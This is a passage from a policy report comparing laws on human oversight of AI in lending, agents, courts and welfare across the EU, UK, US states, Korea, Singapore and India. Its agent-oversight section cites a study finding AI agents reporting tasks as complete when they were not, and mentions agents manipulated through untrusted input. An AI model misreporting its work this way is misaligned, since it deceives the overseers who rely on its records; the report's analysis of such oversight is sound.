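These are abilities, so the bank could comply even if the officer had never overridden a score. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exemptions for purposes such as law enforcement and border control. In other cases, a human on the loop can be enough. The fourth ability does rule out the PDPC's lowest level, in which nobody can override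 an output. Article 14 cannot guarantee that reviewers will override outputs when they should, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) traces the timetable up to 15 August 2026. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 14 was due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 has since revised the schedule for several of the high-risk obligations. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for a delay gave latest dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The binding dates are in Article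 113 of the Act as amended.

Article 34 of South Korea's Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, or products and services based on it, to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. High-impact AI includes systems used in loan screening, hiring and energy supply. The article also requires a risk management plan, explanations of results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, and records. The Act does not list what a supervisor must be able to see or do, so two companies could comply with very different arrangements.

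Enforcement is gentler in Korea than in the EU. If a company neglects supervision, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars) if it disobeys. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Korea's oversight law already applies to applicants but leaves companies much discretion, while the EU's is more detailed but takes effect later.

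### Approval checkpoints for AI agents

All of these rules work best when a system produces one output at a time, but an AI agent works through a task in many steps. Suppose the bank replaces firm B's tool with an agent that collects an applicant's documents, requests missing payslips, compares the documents with tax records, makes a recommendation and sends the letter. One application might involve forty actions. An officer who had to approve each one could take longer than an officer working without the agent, and would soon be tempted to approve them without reading.

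Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) addressed this problem in a separate voluntary framework. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to Computer Weekly. In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA released a revised version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale and warns that constant approval requests cause alert fatigue and automation bias.

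IMDA replaces the three levels with four, which differ in how often the agent must ask:

- The agent proposes and the human operates. The human reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and the human collaborate. The agent asks before significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database, and the human can pause it or take over at any time.
- The agent operates and the human approves. The agent asks only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
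- The agent operates and the human observes. The agent never asks, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

To choose between them, IMDA keeps the PDPC's two axes, now called likelihood and impact, and adds factors specific to agents. Impact rises if the agent can change data as well as read it, if it handles sensitive information, or if its actions are hard to undo. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to plan its own steps, and its exposure to untrusted outside material, which an attacker can use to manipulate it.

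The main mechanism is the checkpoint, where the agent must stop and wait for a person. IMDA suggests checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or legal matters, and before irreversible ones, such as sending messages, making payments or permanently deleting data. It also suggests them for unusual behaviour, for instance when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own, such as approval for purchases above a chosen sum. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, since pages of raw logs are of little use to a reviewer. Reviewers should be able to edit a complicated plan as well as accept or reject it, and the organisation can require a written justification for high-risk actions.

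This is more precise than the Indian committee's "critical decision points". In the loan example, the refusal letter would need approval under IMDA's advice because the agent cannot unsend it. But the officer reviewing it sees only the end of a long process. If the agent misread a payslip at step six, the later steps would build on the error, and the officer would receive a tidy file with a plausible recommendation. IMDA recognises that errors can grow this way. A checkpoint after the agent has read the documents would help more than a second one at the end.

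For example, the Bank of Singapore, a private bank in the OCBC group, already uses AI agents to read tax filings, company reports and property papers and to draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. People check the extracted figures before the process is complete, and designated reviewers approve the final memo. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions on credit, risk or whether to accept a client.

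Dayos, which sells automation software, went further for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, then sorted the requests into tiers. An AI agent handles about 60 per cent, such as password resets, on its own. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. People handle the remaining 10 per cent, including security changes. The three-level scheme has no equivalent of this last tier, since it assumes that the organisation will use AI for the task and covers only how closely people should watch it.

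### Oversight before the agent acts

IMDA advises organisations to limit what agents can do in advance, as well as to place checkpoints. An agent should have only the tools and data that its task needs, and no permissions beyond those of the person who authorises it. Organisations should be able to take a faulty agent offline, and they should run risky work, such as executing code, in a sealed environment. IMDA prefers hard limits to written instructions, which an agent may ignore or lose track of, so organisations should block any tool that an agent must not use. For the bank, this could mean an agent that can draft a refusal but has no access to the system that sends letters.

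Hard limits work for actions that the bank can name beforehand, but they do not help when individually acceptable actions form an unacceptable pattern. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about supervising students and would have objected, but she could not see the problem from any single refusal.

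They conclude that reactive oversight of agents has structural limits. If a person intervenes on each action, the agent loses the autonomy that was the reason for using it. Someone who looks only at overall patterns learns of harm after it has happened. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the task people do worst over long periods, and automation makes it harder. Most of the useful oversight work therefore has to happen before and after the agent acts.

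A manager who delegates to a human employee does something similar, but can rely on training, shared habits and conversation to convey what matters. An agent lacks that professional background, so Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write these things down in a "normative agenda". It sets out the purposes of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand back control. After each period of work, the person compares the record with the agenda and revises the agenda to cover what it left out. In the example, the head of the group would add that student supervision outranks routine requests. Technical limits like those IMDA describes help enforce the agenda, and its hand-back conditions bring in a human at chosen moments, so the proposal supplements checkpoints rather than replacing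 them.

Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act. Readable records would help an overseer understand and monitor the system, an agenda that states its reasons would help them interpret its outputs, and the ability to revise the agenda, together with technical stops, would help them override and halt it. The argument is plausible for understanding and halting but weaker for overriding, because a person who reads the record later cannot reverse an email the agent has already sent. They also leave out the second item on the Article 14 list, awareness of automation bias, although someone who reads a fluent log of an agent's reasons may be as inclined to accept it as a loan officer is to accept a score.

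They raise the most serious objection themselves. A written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a folder of revisions can create the appearance of control even when no one exercises it. They reply that a good agenda and readable records make such pretence easier to detect, but accept that these do not prevent it. The method also takes time and attention, which an employer would have to provide. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. It excludes cases in which several people share oversight or the person in charge is really an institution, and a bank's loan agent would fall under both exclusions.

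They also doubt that current agents are good enough. In a test of live agents, Shapira and colleagues found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. This is a problem for any method that relies on reading records afterwards, because the agent may have written part of the record. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents that cannot yet meet the conditions for effective oversight. IMDA instead asks each organisation to judge whether the risk remaining after its precautions is tolerable. IMDA's approach is reasonable for an agent that handles a company's own password resets, since the company bears most of the harm from a mistake. The case for postponement is stronger for the bank's loan agent, because the bank would be deciding how much risk its applicants should bear.

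## Tests for whether AI assists or decides

A loan officer who confirms a refusal recommended by an AI tool may have weighed the case or simply approved the tool's result. Several governments attach legal consequences to the difference. If the AI only assisted, the applicant has the same rights as any other refused borrower. If it decided, she may also have a right to notice, an explanation or human review, and in the European Union the bank may have broken the law by leaving the decision to software. The bank and the applicant therefore have opposing interests in whether the tool is classed as an assistant.

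In Part 4 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the Indian committee does not distinguish AI that assists a decision from AI that makes one. It recommends the same six actions to "any person involved in developing or deploying AI systems", so a firm whose software summarises loan files receives the same advice as one whose software refuses loans by itself. Its advice to regulators ranks risks by the harm they cause, regardless of whether a person or a system made the decision. The committee's glossary also groups predictions, content, recommendations and decisions together as outputs of AI. The omission matters little while the Guidelines remain voluntary. Once a regulator makes part of them binding, lenders will want to know which tools the duty covers, and the regulator will need a test to tell them.

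### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

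A rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means is easy to escape if read literally, because a single click by an employee adds a human to the process. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which say that human involvement should be more than a token gesture and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic.

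A harder problem arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

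The judges worked through three conditions, all of which must hold before Article 22 applies:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so this was not in dispute.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the court relied on what the German court had found about banks' behaviour: when a consumer applied for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

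The court concluded from this that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so that the score plays a determining role in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. It feared that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of the logic behind the score, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

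Credit scoring remains legal under the ruling, but a score on which lenders rely this heavily is lawful only under one of the three exceptions. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. If banks had regularly lent to people with poor scores, the same score might have fallen outside Article 22.

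It is less clear how the ruling applies to firm B's tool. Firm B sells software, and the bank runs it on its own applicants, so there is no separate agency holding the information. A bank could argue that the court was closing a gap that exists only when three parties are involved. The ruling probably applies anyway. The court's broad definition of a decision does not depend on who does the calculation, and it would be odd if a bank could avoid Article 22 by buying the scoring software instead of the scores.

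### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

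Parliament wrote the idea of the 2018 European guidelines into the statute, which makes it harder to rely on a nominal signature. But it also made the distinction between assisting and deciding matter less. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as describing a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". For most personal data, an organisation may now let software decide if it informs the person, lets them make representations, and gives them ways to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

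The ICO's detailed interpretation is still at an early stage, and it consulted on draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). A note published by the legal directory Chambers and Partners, *What Does the ICO's Warning Against Automated Decision-Making Mean for AI Recruitment*, summarises the regulator's position for employers, which is that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Organisations have not applied this idea consistently so far, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which estimates the costs and effects of the new guidance. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but need not follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

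### Assisting, principal basis and replacement

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and revised several times, applies to federal departments and covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It therefore applies even when an official uses a tool only as an aid and makes the decision herself. A department's duties depend mainly on how much is at stake, which it assesses with a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the two upper levels, a person must make the final decision, so software may only assist.

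The US government uses a test between these extremes for its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, set it out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as a person's civil rights or access to credit, housing or government programmes. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place and requires them to stop using systems that fall short. Because the wording is "a principal basis" and a decision can have several, an agency cannot avoid these requirements simply by pointing to another one.

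California's privacy regulator chose a much narrower test for businesses, with compliance beginning on 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

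The rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business that meets all three parts. Other businesses must notify people before using the technology and explain, among other things, the human's role and what happens to those who opt out. They must answer requests for information about how the system processed a person's data. With some exceptions, they must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. As under the "solely" test, adding a reviewer removes most of the applicant's protection, so it matters a great deal whether the review is real.

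### Colorado's change from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado has changed its test within two years. Its 2024 Act covered AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about lending, jobs or housing. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it could alter the outcome. This threshold was low, because a score that could have changed the result met the definition even if it did not change it.

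The 2024 Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. According to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, and the state replaced it in May. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision from 1 January 2027. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying. The law excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, as well as tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

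If the bank's use of the technology crosses this line, the bank must tell the applicant that it uses the technology. If it refuses her, it must explain in plain language, within 30 days, what part the technology played. She can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and can request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". In California, sufficiently careful human review takes the tool outside the rules, whereas in Colorado human review is mainly a remedy that the applicant can request afterwards.

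To clarify "non-de minimis", the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two definitions for comment. Under the first, an output is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental"; it is not de minimis merely because other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, which may be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role.

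Under both versions, the state would presume material influence if an output such as a score concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it before or during the process (or the company used it to screen what the decision-maker saw), and the outcome was consistent with it. To rebut the presumption under the "trifling" definition, the company would do best to show that the officer recorded a judgment before seeing the score, never saw it, or decided against it. Under the "substantial factor" definition, the company could show that an officer with the necessary understanding and authority had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result. If an officer saw the score first and then read the whole file carefully, the company's rebuttal would be weak under the "trifling" definition and fairly strong under the other.

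Colorado's revised draft of 6 October came closer to California's approach but kept a rebuttable presumption, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). One of the draft's strict examples, described in National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), is a tool that scores employees for promotion. The state would presume that the tool influenced the decision even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and reviewed their files.

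Business groups objected. The CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, had already complained that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's and could disrupt routine operations. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to the standard in the statute. The legislature expressly allowed the Attorney General to adopt presumptions, so an objection to having one at all would be weak. The complaint about breadth is more reasonable, because a manager who interviews everyone may agree with a good scoring tool because both are right. But only the employer, not the candidate, has the notes, logs and files that could show this.

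Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026, and they replace the drafts. *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a company that declines a human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence. It also reports that a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while litigation continues.

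### Three versions of the loan tool

The tests are easiest to compare on the same facts. Suppose firm B sells its tool in three versions. The summary version condenses an applicant's payslips, bank statements and letters into one page, and the officer decides. The scoring version adds a number from 0 to 100, which the officer weighs with the file. The recommending version advises refusal for 300 applicants in a month, and the officer reverses 6 and confirms 294.

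The table shows whether the tool would count as more than assistance under each test, assuming that each law covers the lender. In practice, the Canadian and US federal rules apply to government bodies, and California's apply to businesses above a certain size.

| Test | Summary | Score the officer weighs | Refusals recommended, 6 of 300 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" automated, after SCHUFA | No | No, unless a low score nearly always means refusal | Probably |
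| UK: no "meaningful human involvement" | No | No | Depends on how the officer handled the cases |
| Canada: "assists or replaces" judgment | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| US agencies: "a principal basis" | Usually no | Possibly | Yes |
| California: "replace or substantially replace" | No | No | Only if the officer fails the three-part test |
| Colorado 2024 (replaced): "substantial factor" | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
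| Colorado 2026: "materially influence" | No, if it only summarises | Presumed if the outcome matches the score | Presumed for the 294 |

The tests differ most on the scoring version. If the same bank lends in Denver and Los Angeles and is subject to both states' rules, an applicant refused in Denver would probably learn that a score played a part and could ask for a review. An applicant refused in Los Angeles would have neither right under California's rules on automated decisions, because a competent officer weighed the score. The two rules have different aims. Colorado's legislators wanted people to know when a machine influenced the result, while California's regulator wanted to protect people from decisions that no human really made.

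The recommending version could fall under every test, but for different reasons. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court considered that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases, and here 98 per cent of recommendations stood. California's test depends on what the officer knew, read and had the power to do, rather than on how often recommendations stood. An officer who studied all 300 files and agreed with 294 recommendations would satisfy it.

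The summary version looks harmless under most of the tests, but this is only partly justified. Suppose an applicant missed two payments while she was in hospital and enclosed a letter explaining this. If the summary lists the missed payments but omits the letter, the officer may refuse her without learning the reason. Tests of replacement would still treat the tool as assistance because the officer made the choice. Colorado's exclusion is somewhat safer because it covers tools used "solely" to summarise, and the August drafts defined an inference to include any opinion or characterisation by the technology. A summary with the line "income appears unstable" could therefore lose the exclusion, though one that omits the hospital letter might keep it.

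### Ways round the tests, and the evidence against them

A bank that wanted to avoid the rules could evade each test in a different way. Where the rules cover only "solely" automated decisions, an officer could select a whole list of refusals and click to confirm them. A requirement of meaningful human involvement makes this harder, but the bank could make the review look meaningful with a training certificate and a standard sentence in each file saying that the officer considered all the circumstances. In California, it could give officers written authority to change any decision while managers discourage them from using it.

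An agency could try to avoid a principal-basis test by dividing the work among several tools. If one model scores income, another spending and a third the applicant's history, the agency can argue that no single output was a principal basis, even though the outputs together determined the decision. Canada's directive leaves less room for this argument because it also covers tools that only assist a decision. A department would have to argue that the tool plays no part in the decision, perhaps by calling it workflow software. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, a company could have made a similar argument, that the output was background information that could not have altered the outcome.

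Colorado's new law creates different temptations. A developer could replace the score with a written summary that leads to the same conclusion. A bank could also ask officers to record a judgment before they see the score, then let them revise it freely after seeing it. Recording a judgment first was the best evidence of independence under the "trifling" definition, but if the file keeps only the last version, the judgment will look independent whether or not the score changed it.

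Four kinds of record would help to expose these practices. The most obvious is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers reject. An officer who never departs from the tool over thousands of cases has probably stopped deciding. But an override rate of 2 per cent, or 6 reversals in 300 cases, could reflect a careless officer or an accurate tool. To tell them apart, the bank could have a second team decide the same 300 cases from the original documents, without seeing the recommendations. If the team finds 8 wrongful refusals among the recommendations, including the 6 the officer reversed, the officer caught three-quarters of the errors. If it finds 40, the officer caught at most 15 per cent.

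Override rates based on small samples can also mislead. If careful officers reverse 2 per cent of recommendations on average, an officer who handles 50 of them has about a 36 per cent chance of reversing none (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). A supervisor who assumed that every such officer was rubber-stamping recommendations would accuse many people unfairly, and officers might start reversing a few cases at random to protect themselves. For the same reason, a regulator should be wary of setting a minimum override rate, which would reward reversals whether or not they were correct.

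A short time per case is harder to explain away. If the officer cleared all 300 recommendations in one 7.5-hour day, they spent an average of 90 seconds on each applicant, which is not enough to read a set of bank statements. Logs can also show whether the officer opened the statements, which matters because Colorado requires reviewers to consider the primary evidence and California requires them to analyse other relevant information. A long time on screen proves less, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

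A bank's documents may give an officer full authority to depart from the tool, but the officer may still have strong incentives not to. An investigator could check whether a reversal needs a manager's approval while a confirmation needs one click, and whether the bank counts reversals against an officer's targets. Overriding the tool is also riskier for the officer than confirming its recommendation. If the officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the officer's name is on the loan. If the officer confirms a wrongful refusal, the bank will probably never find out, because it has no repayment record for a loan it did not make.

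A timestamped log showing that the officer recorded a view before the tool displayed its output, and showing every later change to that view, is much better evidence of independent judgment than a sentence the officer adds at the end.

The bank holds nearly all of this evidence, while the applicant has only a letter of refusal, so whoever must prove the point will often lose. The GDPR places the burden on the organisation to demonstrate that its processing complies. Colorado's presumption has a similar effect. The state's Act also requires deployers to keep records demonstrating compliance for at least three years after they are made, but the examples it gives are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of mitigation changes. It does not mention override rates or reviewing times, and a bank that never collected them could not be made to produce them later.

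### Two categories or a continuum

Some researchers doubt that better wording can fix the distinction between assisting and deciding. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, argues that authority moves between people and AI by degrees, so governance should describe positions on continuous scales instead of sorting systems into types such as decision support and automated decision-making. She proposes three scales: who holds authority over the decision, how far the process runs by itself, and how accountability is arranged. Her reasons are that the same system can need strict oversight in one setting and little in another, and that developers keep updating systems after they are classified. Her example is credit, where algorithms that once supported human judgment now decide standard applications by themselves.

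The recommending version of the loan tool shows why this is attractive. Suppose that in its first month the officer reads every file and reverses 30 of 300 recommendations. A year later the officer trusts the tool, skims most files and reverses 6. The bank has changed neither the software nor the written procedure, and there was no particular day when the tool began to decide. Classifying the tool as assistance would have been correct in the first month but might be wrong a year later.

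The main objection to using scales is practical. Banks and courts have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send an applicant a notice or whether a bank broke the law, and companies need to know their duties before they act. Penalising a bank for scoring seven-tenths on a scale of decision authority would be unfair, especially when, as Engin acknowledges, researchers have yet to develop validated measures for her three scales and no long-term study has tested the framework. She also accepts that categories provide "implementation clarity", and her own framework keeps thresholds, which she defines as points on a scale where the requirements change in kind.

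The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reliance on AI is a matter of degree, and the law has to draw a line somewhere, as it does with age and speed, but legislators can set different thresholds for different requirements. A notice costs little, so a low threshold such as Colorado's is reasonable for it, although companies have a point that people may stop reading notices that appear on everything. A full human reconsideration is expensive and suits cases where the tool played a larger part or the harm is serious. An outright ban needs the highest threshold, since it also prevents automated decisions that would have helped people.

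Canada's directive instead covers tools that assist human decision-makers as well as tools that replace them, and the impact level determines how much the department must do. A department therefore gains little by adding a nominal signature to argue that its tool only assists. At the upper levels, however, a person must make the final decision, and a department could still meet that requirement with an official who signs whatever the system recommends.

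## Assisting and deciding in courts, welfare and medicine

Even if a rule requires a person to make the final decision, that person may do no more than sign. The Indian Supreme Court's AI Committee has proposed banning some uses of AI in court outright to address this problem. In the southern Indian state of Telangana, officials could overrule the government's welfare software but often accepted its mistakes. In the United States, Utah is openly letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments while physicians check less and less of its work.

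### The Supreme Court's draft rules

The Supreme Court of India (2026) published its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts on 3 June 2026. They have no legal force yet, but would apply to every court in the country and to tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes. The committee extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July. On 28 November, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, the former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud was still suggesting changes before the court finalises them. The final rules may not start everywhere at once, because the chief justice of each High Court would choose the date for the courts in its jurisdiction.

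Regulation 4 sets the central rule that every AI system must work "solely in an assistive capacity". Only judges decide questions of law, fact and justice, and Regulation 20 makes the human judge "the determinative authority in all adjudicative decisions". The committee therefore distinguishes assisting from deciding, which the national Guidelines do not. It also defines human-in-the-loop more strictly than the Guidelines' glossary does, requiring a human to review and verify the output and keep the final decision. An officer who uses AI is solely responsible for the result and cannot blame an opaque system or a hallucination (a plausible but invented output).

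Regulation 19 lists the permitted uses, each of which needs written approval from the court's AI authorities and supervision by a named officer. A designated officer must certify automatic transcripts, and a human must verify translations and must review fraud-detection results before anyone acts on them. Courts could also use AI to explain procedure through chatbots, help people with disabilities, and remove names from judgments before publication. The list is illustrative, so a court could approve other uses if it recorded its reasons.

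Regulation 20 lists nine prohibitions, which the committee calls absolute. Courts could not use AI to score a person's risk of fleeing or reoffending, assess eligibility for bail, judge whether a witness is credible, or predict how parties, witnesses or lawyers will behave. They could not use opaque systems where a party's rights or liberty might be materially affected. The regulation would also ban using AI to monitor people in court without legal authority and submitting AI output as independent evidence without disclosing its origin.

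The prohibitions vary in strength. The ban on risk scores is absolute and applies however carefully a judge would read the score. An inspector can enforce it by checking which software a court runs, without having to work out how a judge reasoned. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) notes that some American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, which has led to long disputes over bias and secrecy. The Indian committee avoids those disputes by excluding such tools.

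The ban on automated outcomes is weaker because it covers only outcomes a court reaches by algorithm "alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI-generated material. A judge's signature could be enough to avoid the ban, as with other tests that use the word "solely". Judges may also use AI output on sentencing if they treat it as advisory and evaluate the question independently. A program would not be allowed to estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending, but it could apparently suggest a four-year sentence if the court's authorities had approved that use.

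The committee also encourages courts to use AI. Regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and a court that refuses a tool must record its reasons. Regulation 17 adopts the third sutra, Innovation over Restraint, including its condition that all other things be equal. But innovation must respect the other principles, and nobody may relax the prohibitions. The national committee set no such limits on the trade-off between innovation and protection.

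A permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court would set minimum standards for all courts. Its members would include six judges, an IT ministry official, lawyers and technical experts. Each High Court would have a committee of judges to approve AI systems after an impact assessment, and a secretariat to keep a database of incidents. Every court would keep a register of its AI tools and audit them at least once a year.

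The judiciary would therefore adopt, approve and audit AI itself. The committee wants all audits done in-house, with no source code or data shared with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. This protects confidential court records but leaves litigants dependent on the court's own assessment of its tools. Chandrachud wants independent audits, training for district judges, and a way for litigants to challenge AI errors such as mistranslations. The draft's special complaint procedure covers only harm from prohibited uses, so if a permitted tool mistranslated a litigant's evidence, the litigant would need to use ordinary legal remedies. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, whose members file cases in the court, also urged caution.

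### The Kerala and Gujarat policies

Two High Courts have rules on AI in force. Kerala's High Court issued the first policy in July 2025, covering the state's district judges and their staff. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* sets out its ten guidelines. Judges may not use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use only approved tools, which excludes ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and courts must record every use, noting the tool and how a human verified the output. Unlike a general promise of human control, these records would give an investigator something to examine.

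Gujarat's policy followed on 4 April 2026, according to *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026). It covers High Court staff and the district courts, and a breach counts as misconduct. Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal said the aim was to protect public trust, not to prohibit AI, according to LiveLaw.

The Gujarat rules are stricter than the Supreme Court's draft in most respects, but they are not always consistent. In the text that TaxGuru reproduces, the rules ban AI "directly or indirectly" from any aspect of adjudication, including applying the law, but permit it for statutory interpretation and "any preparatory intellectual work supporting adjudication". They also prohibit AI from preparing judgments but allow it to generate an outline, which the judge must review and rewrite. A judge trying to comply would have to guess which tasks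 count as preparation and which as adjudication.

### Listing, summaries and research

The Supreme Court's committee attaches specific conditions to transcription and translation, but not to docket prioritisation, document summaries or legal research, all of which could influence a case without producing anything that looks like a decision.

Docket prioritisation means ranking cases to decide which a court hears first. The committee classes the listing of cases as an administrative function, but the order can affect how long a person stays in jail. Suppose a district judge has 2,200 cases, the average Chandrachud gave, and takes up 20 a day. A bail applicant waits two days in jail if the application is 40th in the list and four weeks if it is 400th. The ban on risk scores would not apply, because the software scores the urgency of a case instead of predicting a person's behaviour.

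Listing cases could also receive less checking than other uses. Under Regulation 8, the secretariat can certify tools used only for administrative work as reliable, and then nobody has to verify each output in advance. The courts would have to tell the parties if a tool materially assisted with case management, and the ban on opaque systems might apply. But even an explainable ranking tool could delay a prisoner's hearing. Regulation 12 provides a better basis for control because it requires a human in the loop for applications that pose higher risks to personal liberty. The committee should make clear that this covers listing.

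The Supreme Court Observer also asks how automated listing fits with the Chief Justice's power as "Master of the Roster" to decide which judges hear which cases. Eklavya Dwivedi, a lawyer it interviewed, thinks software could make this power more transparent. He cautions that the software would rely only on the pleadings, which lawyers write to suit their clients, and suggests that courts could penalise inaccurate ones. He foresees no great danger, but his caveat points to the risk that lawyers will learn which phrases move a case up the list and use them, leaving prisoners without lawyers behind.

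Gujarat reduces this risk by limiting AI-assisted scheduling to anonymised data such as the type of case, its complexity and the judges' workload. Such data is harder to manipulate, but it would not show that one of two bail applicants is seriously ill. An officer would still need to look for urgent cases that the ranking missed.

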